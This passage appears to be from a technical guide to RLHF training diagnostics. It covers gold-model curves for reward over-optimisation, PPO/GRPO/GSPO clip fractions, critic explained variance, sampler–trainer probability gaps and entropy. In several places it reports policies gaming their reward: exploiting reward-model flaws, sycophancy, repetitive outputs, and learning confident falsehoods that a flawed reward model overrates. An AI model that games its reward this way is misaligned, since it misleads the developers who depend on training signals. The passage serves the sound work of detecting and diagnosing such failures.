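Human annotators are less consistent than simulated ones. *AlpacaFarm* used language models as simulated annotators to test what makes over-optimisation appear. With noise-free labels from GPT-4, the win rate kept rising as best-of-$n$ drew more samples. The lowest tested rate of random label flipping that made the win rate turn down was 25%. Gao and colleagues, however, found clear declines with noise-free labels. The size of the proxies or the amount of optimisation may explain the difference, but the two results show that the shape of a simulated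 gold line depends on how the simulation is set up.

A gold model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-$n$ answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, which scored 0.55, so the gold line for this prompt ends higher than it was at the right answer.

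Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy are more serious, because they delay the apparent peak or hide it. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to people. They also note that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

For a story-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained a gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. The judge was useful but imperfect, agreeing with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. In one run, the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501, which means that the gold judge would prefer the best checkpoint's stories to the last one's about 85% of the time. Without the gold line, a developer would have kept the last checkpoint.

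In another run, however, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating opened with the same line. The gold judge compares stories in pairs, so it could not detect this repetition across the full set. The gold ratings also favoured proxies that gave a verdict without reasoning, but when a larger judge compared the best outputs from the two kinds of proxy, it agreed with that preference in only 42 of 80 cases. All the judges came from the same model family, and no people rated the stories.

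Tests of human preference can also miss a failure. Lambert recounts that before the sycophantic GPT-4o update was released, offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new model, although expert testers had reported that something felt off.

A sensible compromise is to draw the gold line with a model and have people check it at a few points. They could compare the checkpoint at the line's peak with an earlier one and a later one. If they prefer the peak to the later checkpoint, the fall in the gold score is real. If they prefer the earlier checkpoint to the peak, the policy began to deteriorate before the gold score started to fall.

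## Clipping statistics and value-function curves

Clipping statistics describe individual updates, whereas reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy show a run's cumulative progress. The clip fraction is the share of tokens (or, in some algorithms, responses) whose probability ratio lies outside the permitted range. It is usually plotted against training steps.

### What counts as clipped

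With the standard setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipping band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token's ratio reaches 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the objective takes the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2, which is the constant 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the update. If its advantage is −1, the objective takes the smaller of −1.3 and −1.2, which is −1.3. This value still depends on the ratio, so the token still contributes a gradient that lowers its probability.

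| Ratio | Advantage | Outside the band | Gradient removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| 1.3 | Negative | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | Positive | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | Negative | Yes | Yes |

The share of tokens outside the clipping band is therefore different from the share that lose their gradient. If 10% of tokens lie outside the band and three in ten of those still contribute to the gradient, the first measure is 10% and the second is 7% for the same update. The monitoring code in Verma's guide uses the first, counting every ratio outside the band whatever the sign of the advantage. Hugging Face defines TRL's PPO figure as the fraction of policy updates that are clipped, which sounds more like the second. A library's source code shows which measure it uses, because only the second requires the advantage.

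The narrower count leaves out some of the most dangerous tokens, those with a high ratio and a negative advantage. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO weights each token's gradient by its ratio. This weight cannot exceed $1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, but it has no upper limit when the advantage is negative. A token with a ratio of 5 and a negative advantage therefore gets five times the weight of a token whose probability has not changed.

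TRL's PPO trainer also averages the clip fraction over its passes through each batch before logging it. By default, it makes four passes, with one update per pass. All ratios are 1 in the first pass, so nothing is clipped. If the clip fractions in the four passes are 0%, 4%, 8% and 12%, the log shows 6%.

GRPO logs in TRL also separate the two bounds. Von Csefalvay lists the names as "clip_ratio/low_mean" and "clip_ratio/high_mean", with "clip_ratio/region_mean" for the whole band. Upper clipping limits increases in a token's probability, and lower clipping limits decreases. The whole-band figure can stay flat while one rises and the other falls. A token that starts with a probability above about 0.83 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Upper clipping therefore affects only less likely tokens, which is one way clipping changes the policy's entropy.

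### Rules of thumb and their evidence

A higher clip fraction suggests larger updates relative to the chosen clipping band. According to von Csefalvay's guide, a fraction above 30% means the learning rate is too high for the band, while one below 1% means the learning rate is very conservative or something else is wrong. A rising fraction means updates are becoming more aggressive, and it often comes before a sharp rise in KL divergence.

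The guide cites no experiment or earlier source for either threshold. It also says that most updates are clipped above 30%, which is true only above 50%. Its sample code checks for "clip_ratio/low" and "clip_ratio/high", which don't match the names the guide lists, so its warnings would never appear in a GRPO run that used the listed names.

The 1% threshold doesn't fit the available measurements. When Hugging Face ran OpenAI's original RLHF code for comparison in 2023, the clip fraction was 0.46% early in training, and that code worked. In the GSPO experiments described below, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as a carefully tuned GRPO baseline. Since GSPO can't have clipped more than 100% of its tokens, the baseline can't have clipped much more than 1%.

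The evidence for 30% is no better. A high fraction of clipped tokens can also have causes other than the learning rate, and lowering the learning rate would not address them. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with an automatic checker. Adding an entropy bonus to PPO's loss raised both the fraction of clipped tokens and the KL divergence, while accuracy fell.

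No single clip-fraction threshold could suit every run, because the fraction depends on the width of the clipping range, the number of updates per batch and how clipped samples are counted. Narrowing the range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the clip fraction even if the policy changes by the same amount. A change in the clip fraction within one run, at fixed settings, is more informative than its absolute value.

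### Ratio histograms and extremes

The clip fraction does not show how far outside the band the ratios lie. A histogram of the ratios does, and Hugging Face's 2023 reproduction of the OpenAI code shows what the extremes can add. The original used TensorFlow and the reproduction used PyTorch. Both have an optimiser called Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, but they apply the constant differently. With the same setting, PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. Hugging Face compared the two on the same recorded prompts, responses and rewards, and added a version of its own that copied TensorFlow's formula:

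| Optimiser | Clip fraction | Mean ratio | Variance of ratio | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's Adam | 0.46% | 1.005 | 0.0008 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| PyTorch's Adam | 2.0% | 1.011 | 0.0054 | 0.40 | 1.81 |
| TensorFlow formula in PyTorch | 0.52% | 1.004 | 0.0008 | 0.73 | 1.25 |

A clip fraction of 2% would satisfy the rule of thumb, but the original's 0.46% would not. The difference had little effect on a small GPT-2 model, but with the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam caused much bigger spikes in KL divergence, up to 17.5 nats with one seed.

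The mean ratio hardly moved, and there is a mathematical reason. Over fresh samples from the old policy, the ratio averages exactly 1 for any new policy:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 1$$

The identity holds only roughly in training because the responses in a batch are also used to update the policy. Hugging Face advises PPO users to check that the mean ratio, logged as "val/ratio", stays around 1, and treats values such as 2 or 0.1 as signs of drastic updates. Such values deserve attention, but a mean near 1 doesn't rule out drastic updates. A mean far from 1 may also come from a few very large ratios, or from computing the two probabilities with different software.

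The variance is a better guide to the size of an update. For small updates it is about twice the KL divergence between successive policies, as it was in these runs, so the two curves carry nearly the same information.

The histogram also shows the shape of the tails. In the original code's run, the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.028, so the edges of the clipping band were about seven standard deviations from the mean. About one token in 220 fell outside the band, whereas a normal distribution would put almost none there. The probabilities of most tokens had therefore barely changed, but a few had changed a lot. A logarithmic vertical axis makes those few visible.

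The maximum probability ratio in a batch comes from a single token and tends to grow with batch size, so the 99.9th percentile gives a steadier curve. Extreme ratios matter less for very unlikely tokens. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0003 gives a ratio of 3 but moves almost no probability mass, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.56 and changes the policy considerably. Plotting each ratio against the token's probability under the old policy separates these cases.

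Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and an update can change which experts a token uses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that after each update of a 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response were different, which made token ratios fluctuate drastically. A wide histogram of token ratios in such a model may therefore reflect this rerouting more than learning.

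### One ratio for a whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues, who proposed GSPO, define its single ratio per response as

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. When GSPO clips a response, all of its tokens drop out of the update together.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using automatically checked tasks and four updates per batch. The clipping range extended 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it for GSPO, and 0.2 below and 0.27 above for GRPO. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, and adjusting the ranges did not close the gap. GSPO still reached higher training accuracy and better benchmark scores for the same compute.

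Zheng, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. However, the two clip fractions count tokens differently. GSPO clips whole responses, so one clipped response of 5,000 tokens adds 5,000 to its count, even if the probabilities of most of those tokens hardly changed. Clip fractions from different algorithms therefore cannot be compared, and the result doesn't suggest that a GRPO run would benefit from more clipping.

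GSPO's band is very narrow, but it still allows a response's probability to change substantially. A 1,000-token response reaches the upper limit when its total probability has grown by a factor of $1.0004^{1000}$, or about 1.5. If GSPO used GRPO's usual limit of 1.2, the factor would be $1.2^{1000}$, or about $10^{79}$.

Verma warns against switching to GSPO while keeping the band of ±0.2. The clip fraction will then be near zero, which looks like a stable run but means that the updates have no effective limit. The opposite mistake is to leave out the exponent $1/|y_i|$ and use the raw ratio of the two response probabilities, which varies so widely that nearly every response falls outside the band. Verma says the gradient then vanishes, but this is only partly right, because responses with a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1 are not clipped and are weighted in the update by the ratio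 itself. The run could therefore diverge as well as stall.

Verma's rule is that a clip fraction near 0% or 100% means the clipping band is on the wrong scale. This is a sensible first check after a change of algorithm, but the clip fraction can also stay near 0% in ordinary GRPO and PPO runs that have no fault.

### How much the threshold matters

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of clipping thresholds. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on automatically checked mathematics. For each recipe, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy against compute and estimated the accuracy at which the curve levels off.

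| Algorithm | What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Upper threshold | The ceiling rose to a best range, then fell |
| GSPO | Order of magnitude of the band | 0.0001 worked less well than 0.001; small changes mattered little |
| CISPO | Cap on the ratio: 4, 5 or 8 | No significant difference |

CISPO caps the importance-sampling ratio and uses it only to weight each token's gradient. Its clip fraction is therefore the share of tokens whose weight was reduced, and these tokens still contribute to the gradient.

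The DAPO result is unusual because most settings the team tested changed how fast a run improved but not the level it eventually reached. The result may depend on the rest of the recipe, though. When the team replaced CISPO with the DAPO loss in its final recipe, the estimated ceiling stayed within the error margin of 0.02, and only the efficiency changed.

For GSPO, the published clipping band did not transfer to this setup. Upper thresholds of 0.004 and 0.005 worked about equally well, and both are at least ten times the value Zheng, Liu and colleagues used. Several GSPO runs also diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint stabilised the 8-billion-parameter model but not a larger one, and Khatri and colleagues found no bug that would explain the divergence. A developer has to try several bands to find the right order of magnitude, because the clip fraction alone does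 not show which band works best.

### When every ratio is 1

If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the clip fraction is always zero, however high the learning rate. The trainer computes the ratios before each update, when the current policy is still the old policy, so every ratio is 1. The first example command in Hugging Face's PPO documentation sets one pass and one mini-batch, so a user who runs it will see a flat line at zero.

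The mean and variance of the ratio have the same problem, as does any estimate of the KL divergence between successive policies that uses the same probabilities. With several updates per batch, the logged values still don't reflect the last update.

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on automatically scored programming problems, always using responses from the latest policy. The clip fraction stays at zero in this kind of training, so a plot of it could not have shown that the reward under ordinary PPO collapsed repeatedly.

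To fix this, one can compute the batch's probabilities again after the final update and plot the ratios from those. This requires one extra forward pass without gradients, and doing it every tenth batch would be enough to catch a badly chosen learning rate.

Clipping does not strictly bound the probability ratio, as Lian notes, and even a correct measurement of update size does not show whether the reward is right. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward model through hundreds of small updates that all stay well inside the clipping range.

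### Explained variance and critic loss

PPO's value function, often called the critic, has its own curves. The critic loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual return, where the return is the penalised reward that followed a token. Explained variance puts the same comparison on a scale that does not depend on the size of the rewards:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

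Here $R$ is the return and $V$ the prediction. An explained variance of 1 means that the critic accounts for all the variation in returns. A critic that always predicts the same number scores 0, and a negative value means that the prediction errors vary more than the returns themselves. TRL's PPO trainer logs the critic loss but not the explained variance, so users have to compute it themselves.

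An invented example shows why both curves are useful:

| Situation | Variance of returns | Variance of errors | Average error | Explained variance | Critic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| Responses score more alike | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| All returns jump by 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| All rewards and predictions double | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.2 |

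A jump in critic loss may mean that the policy has started to receive very different rewards, perhaps because it has found a loophole, and the critic does not yet predict them well. The reward scale may also have changed, or the critic's update may have been too large. Explained variance can fall because the critic has become worse or because the returns vary less. Plotting the variance of the critic's errors and the variance of the returns separately shows which of these happened.

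Some of the loss is unavoidable. For a given prompt or partial response $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V - R)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(V - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)$$

The first term is the critic's error, and the second is the randomness of the returns. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As the policy improves from solving a problem 5% of the time to 50%, the loss of a perfect critic rises from 0.05 to 0.25. If the policy solves every problem half of the time, no critic can predict from the prompt alone which attempts will succeed, so the best possible explained variance is zero. One can estimate the randomness by sampling several responses per prompt, then subtract it from the loss.

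The critic also has a clip fraction. With TRL's default setting, moving a prediction more than 0.2 from its value at the start of the batch does not reduce the loss any further. This limit is in units of reward, so a reward model with widely spread scores will cause more clipping than one whose scores are close together.

### The critic before a collapse

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes rising critic loss as a warning sign. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and some runs collapsed despite a KL penalty. The critic loss rose significantly before or during the collapse. To remedy this, they went back three iterations and continued with a fresh critic.

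This observation comes from tuning and does not show how often the loss rose without a collapse. The loss sometimes rises only when the collapse happens, which leaves little time to act. The remedy replaced both the policy and the critic, so it does not show which one caused the collapse.

Training losses can converge stably even when the policy is exploiting the reward model. This happened in a 2023 run by Zheng and colleagues, in which the policy settled on a few high-scoring patterns. A critic can learn to predict the rewards of such a policy, and the prediction may even be easier because repetitive responses earn similar scores.

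Developers often initialise the critic from the reward model, which has learned to score finished responses, whereas the critic must predict the outcome at every token. Zheng and colleagues found that starting from the reward model or from the instruction-tuned model gave similar results, but that training the critic before the policy made runs more stable. The choice of starting model seems to matter more on tasks with long chains of reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that initialising the critic from a reward model on such tasks led to shorter responses and falling validation scores as soon as training began, and it links the failure to biased value estimates. If the explained variance is near or below zero when policy updates begin, that is a reason to train the critic for longer beforehand.

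Zhou and colleagues identify two further problems, both on automatically scored tasks. One comes from discarding responses that hit the length limit. If the critic is not trained on them, it learns the average reward of finished responses only, and the policy then optimises that average. In their runs, the reward among finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. The critic loss on the finished responses could look excellent throughout. Explained variance should therefore be calculated with the unfinished responses included, even if the policy update leaves them out.

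The other problem is that prompts with highly variable returns dominate the critic's updates. For the critic's final layer, the expected squared gradient is proportional to the same sum of error and randomness as the loss, so randomness accounts for most of it once the error is small. Zhou and colleagues measured critic gradients for 512 responses at each of three checkpoints. Prompts with more variable returns tended to produce larger gradients, especially at the later checkpoints.

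Their method trains the critic on all responses, gives noisy prompts less weight and uses somewhat smaller critic batches. It remained stable on all three tasks they tried, and its best validation scores were 2% to 15% higher than ordinary PPO's in relative terms. They ran each method only once per task, so the smallest gain may be due to chance. To monitor the critic, the team plots explained variance together with the size of the critic's gradient before clipping. The gradient curve can reveal a few outlying responses that barely change the average loss.

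GRPO has no critic, so a GRPO run has no value-function curves. Its baseline is the group's average score, which cannot drift away from the current policy as a critic can, but is noisy in small groups. With eight responses, the standard error of that average is about 35% of the standard deviation of scores for the prompt. The closest equivalent to a critic plot is a histogram of the score spread within each group.

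## Probability gaps between the sampling engine and the trainer

PPO and GRPO assume that the responses in a batch were sampled from the old policy with the probabilities the trainer has stored. In most systems this is only approximately true, because an inference engine such as vLLM generates the responses, while separate training software computes the probabilities used in the updates. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. Nearly all the evidence about this training–inference mismatch comes from mathematics problems with automatic checkers, so it is less certain how much the mismatch matters in runs with a learned reward model.

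### Why the probabilities differ

The sampling engine and the trainer usually store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. At this precision, the order of additions can change the result. BF16 has no number between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Real software does most sums at higher precision, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The order can change with the batch size and how the GPU divides the work.

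The programs also round at different points. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) explain in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that an inference engine may fuse several operations and keep the intermediate results in 32-bit precision. Training software that runs the same operations separately may round each intermediate result to BF16. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can cause the two programs to send the same token to different experts.

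The sampler and the trainer give most tokens nearly the same probability, but sometimes they differ on which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, using the same weights, gave a probability of 56% to a colon followed by a line break.

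A policy gradient is an average over responses that the policy itself would write. If $\mu$ is the sampler's distribution and $\pi$ the trainer's, the trainer actually estimates the first of these two averages, although it needs the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

A run that makes one update from each fresh batch is nominally on-policy, meaning that it learns only from its current policy's responses. The mismatch between the sampling engine's probabilities and the trainer's makes it slightly off-policy. Ordinary clipping does not correct this, because the trainer usually recomputes the old probabilities itself, so every ratio starts at 1 no matter how much the sampler's probabilities differed.

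### Measuring the gap

For each sampled token, each plot needs the log-probability the sampler recorded when it generated the token and the one the trainer computes before any update. Both must come from the same weights, or the gap will also include ordinary changes in the policy. This can happen in systems that sample and train at the same time, where the sampler's weights may be several updates old.

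The most direct plot is a scatter with the sampler's probability for each token on the horizontal axis and the trainer's on the vertical axis. If the two agree perfectly, every point lies on the diagonal. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted this in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* for a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to competition mathematics questions. The points lay closer to the diagonal in FP16 than in BF16, another 16-bit format with a much larger range but one-eighth the precision. Vertical stripes suggest coarse rounding in the sampler, since BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) traces abnormal clusters of token probabilities in mixture-of-experts models to the limited precision of inference engines.

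The scatter makes disagreements about unlikely tokens hard to see. A token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 appears to lie on the diagonal, although one is ten times the other. Plotting the ratio instead has the opposite weakness, because it barely moves for tokens that both programs consider near-certain. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the difference in log-odds. With $p$ the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ the sampler's,

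$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

A difference of $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a ratio of 2.7 when $p$ is 0.01 but only 1.02 when $p$ is 0.99. In a mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of 1.8 between the least and most confident tokens, while the typical size of the log-ratio varied by a factor of about 300,000. A single threshold on a histogram of $\varepsilon$ can therefore work for nearly all tokens.

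To follow the mismatch over a run, researchers reduce it to one number per step. Ke and colleagues plot the KL divergence from the sampler to the trainer, averaged over tokens, as does *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use the mean absolute gap in log-perplexity:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\log \pi(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \mu(y_i \mid x_i)\big|$$

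This version of perplexity sums over a response's tokens instead of averaging over them as usual, so the gap tends to grow with response length. Before training, Ke and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.00065 nats per token for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose responses averaged about 5,600 tokens. That adds up to 3.7 nats per response, so the sampler typically assigned a whole response about 40 times the probability that the trainer did. Like the summed KL divergence, the curve is best read beside mean response length.

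### One bad token

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a failure in training on image-understanding tasks that began with very few tokens. In some responses, a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average. According to the report, such a token is noise that a sampler that matched the trainer would rarely produce, and the text after it becomes unreliable. Training on this text makes improbable tokens more likely, so later batches contain more garbled responses and entropy rises.

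An average over tokens would hardly register the start of this process. Take a batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each, in which every token's two probabilities differ by 0.001. If one token's probabilities change to 0.45 and 0.01, the mean absolute difference rises from 0.001 to 0.0010009. The log-perplexity gap of the affected response can change by 3.8 nats, but the batch average changes by only about 0.007. The LongCat team instead counted the responses that contain at least one token with a difference above 0.4:

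$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_t \big|\pi(y_{i,t}) - \mu(y_{i,t})\big| > 0.4\Big]$$

Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. In the example, the count goes from 0 to 1. In the LongCat runs, the count rose with entropy and gradient size, and the reward eventually fell. The count also depends on length, since a longer response has more chances to contain a bad token.

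The team first tried truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by $\pi/\mu$ up to a cap, but this delayed the collapse by only a few steps. It may have failed because it nearly removes the gradient of the bad token, whose ratio is about 0.02, but leaves the tokens after it with weights near 1. The team then discarded every response with a large enough gap at any token, along with responses of unusually high entropy, and training became stable.

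Both filters would remove garbled responses whatever their cause, and the team applied them together, so their success does not prove that the mismatch started the collapse.

### The collapse around step 300

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. The log-perplexity gap widened at around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. A gap that widens at the same time as the failure helps with diagnosis but gives little warning. Qi and colleagues were more optimistic about early warning, because in their experiments the mismatch grew before the collapse in every algorithm that failed.

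Zhang and colleagues argue that optimisation partly causes the gap. The gradient's size grew along with the gap, although it should shrink as a model fits its training data, and they take this as a sign of increasing noise. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the gap without any change to the software or its rounding. They hypothesise that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects.

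An earlier sign was the jump in average response length at around step 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the response length. Tripling the length therefore raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow much less.

The remedy is to halve the learning rate at regular intervals of 1.8 times the step at which length surges. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at about step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 only postponed it. An 8-billion-parameter model had its surge at about step 90 and did best with an interval of 160. The factor of 1.8 is based on two closely related models, so developers will probably need to tune it.

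### Removing the mismatch

The clearest test of whether the mismatch matters is to remove it and change nothing else. Zhong and colleagues built an inference engine, VeXact, to do this. It uses the same model code as the trainer and adds numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, so its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

The first comparison of VeXact with vLLM used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a simple policy-gradient method with one update per batch and no clipping. The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward kept rising to 0.753 and the validation reward to 0.534.

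GRPO gave a similar result on a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Sampler | Old probabilities from | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Either program, since they agree | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Sampler | Fell to about 0.4 |

VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds. Using the sampler's probabilities in the ratio did not solve the problem, because the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the policy. Zhong and colleagues checked this on school mathematics problems by recomputing token probabilities after each of the first ten updates. With vLLM, 17.3% of these probabilities had moved in the direction opposite to the sign of the token's advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

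The usual KL curves did not show the start of the decline. When the trainer supplied the old probabilities, the estimated divergence between successive policies stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. That estimate uses only the trainer's probabilities, so it cannot show the gap between the trainer and the sampler, which has to be computed from the probabilities of both.

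Ke and colleagues found that removing a small part of the mismatch can be enough. They changed the trainer so that it rounded at the same points as the sampler in one component, the rotary position embedding, which encodes where each token stands in the text. The table shows the KL divergence per token between the two programs, measured on fixed responses before training:

| Model | Divergence before the change | After the change | Reduction |
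|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 0.00051 | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00074 | 0.00072 | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00038 | 0.00034 | 9% |

All three models collapsed without the change and trained stably with it, as did a fourth. No threshold on the average gap could have separated the stable runs from the collapsed ones, because Qwen3-1.7B was stable at 0.00072 while Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed at 0.00038. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in different parts of the model affect the updates differently, which an average over tokens cannot show.

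The change also raised the trainer's precision, which might have helped by itself, but another of their experiments makes this less likely. They ran the sampler and the trainer each in two modes, with and without fused operations. Training was stable when the modes matched and collapsed when they differed. Switching only the sampler to the less precise mode rescued a run whose trainer already used that mode.

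### Cause or symptom

These experiments show that the mismatch can cause a collapse, at least for the models and mathematics problems tested. Instability may still make the gap grow during a run. A small initial mismatch biases the updates, these change the policy, and the two programs' probabilities may differ more for the changed policy. Qi and colleagues saw the end of such a process, with tokens that had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other. They too suspected a bias in the optimisation but had not confirmed it.

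The learning-rate experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this account as well as their own. Smaller updates would keep the policy out of sensitive regions and would also limit the damage from a biased gradient. Their study has no run with matched programs, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

Results with FP16 are mixed. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, switching both the sampling engine and the trainer to FP16 prevented the collapse and raised training accuracy to 99%, whereas ordinary GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training framework. Zhang and colleagues still saw a collapse in FP16. Yu and colleagues tried it on three mixture-of-experts models and gained less than 0.3 percentage points over no correction, which is within the variation between seeds. FP16 reduces rounding errors without making the two programs identical, so a collapse in FP16 does not rule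 out the mismatch as the cause.

Measurements by Yu and colleagues help explain why higher precision may not be enough. They compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, each on about 12 million sampled tokens. In the dense model, the log-odds difference $\varepsilon$ never exceeded 2.13 in absolute value, and most differences were tiny, as expected from rounding. In the mixture-of-experts model, the largest absolute difference was 19.4.

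Much of this heavy tail is linked to routing. On average, the two programs chose different experts at 3.7 of the model's 24 layers, and they agreed at every layer for only 8% of the positions examined. Differences between their log-probabilities were nearly twice as spread out at positions where they disagreed at seven or more layers as at positions where they fully agreed. Even where they fully agreed, the differences were three times as spread out as in the dense model. Different routing of earlier tokens may account for some of that. Yu and colleagues conclude that routing amplifies the mismatch but is not its only source. They did not test what happens when both programs are forced to use the same experts.

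Their own correction caps only ratios above 1, because those account for 99.96% of the ratio's variance in a trained model. The LongCat token has a ratio of about 0.02, so a developer who watches only the large ratios would miss tokens like it. A histogram of $\varepsilon$ should therefore show both tails.

Two checks could help show whether the probability gap is a cause or a symptom of a run's collapse. The first is to score a fixed set of responses with both the sampling engine and the trainer at every checkpoint. If the gap grows on these responses, the weights have become more sensitive to numerical error. If it grows only on new responses, the policy has started to write longer text or text on which the two programs disagree more. The second is to resume from a checkpoint shortly before the collapse with matched programs. If the run still collapses, the mismatch is no longer driving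 it.

### Failures without a gap

The rounding differences do not depend on the source of the reward, so the gap will also exist in training on human preferences. It is unclear how often the gap causes a collapse there. Conversational answers are often shorter than chains of mathematical reasoning, so errors add up over fewer tokens, and preference training usually includes a KL penalty, which the runs by Zhang and colleagues did not have.

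A gap of zero means only that the sampling engine and the trainer compute the same probabilities. Both may still have the same error, such as prompts in the wrong format. The gap may also be zero while the policy exploits its reward, because none of these plots uses the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates confident falsehoods, a policy trained with VeXact can learn to write them without any change in the scatter plot, the log-perplexity gap or the count of mismatched responses.

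## Entropy curves

An entropy curve shows how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are during training. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token at every position, it writes almost the same response to a prompt each time, leaving little difference between responses for training to learn from. Most research on these curves uses mathematics problems with automatic checkers. The main exception is Çağatan and Akgün's work, which used a learned reward model.

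### Tokens, responses and answers

At a position $s$, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the token entropy is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Two invented distributions over four tokens show the scale:

| Next-token distribution | Probabilities | Entropy | Effective number of choices, $e^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
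| Confident | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 nats | 1.2 |
| Undecided | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 nats | 4 |

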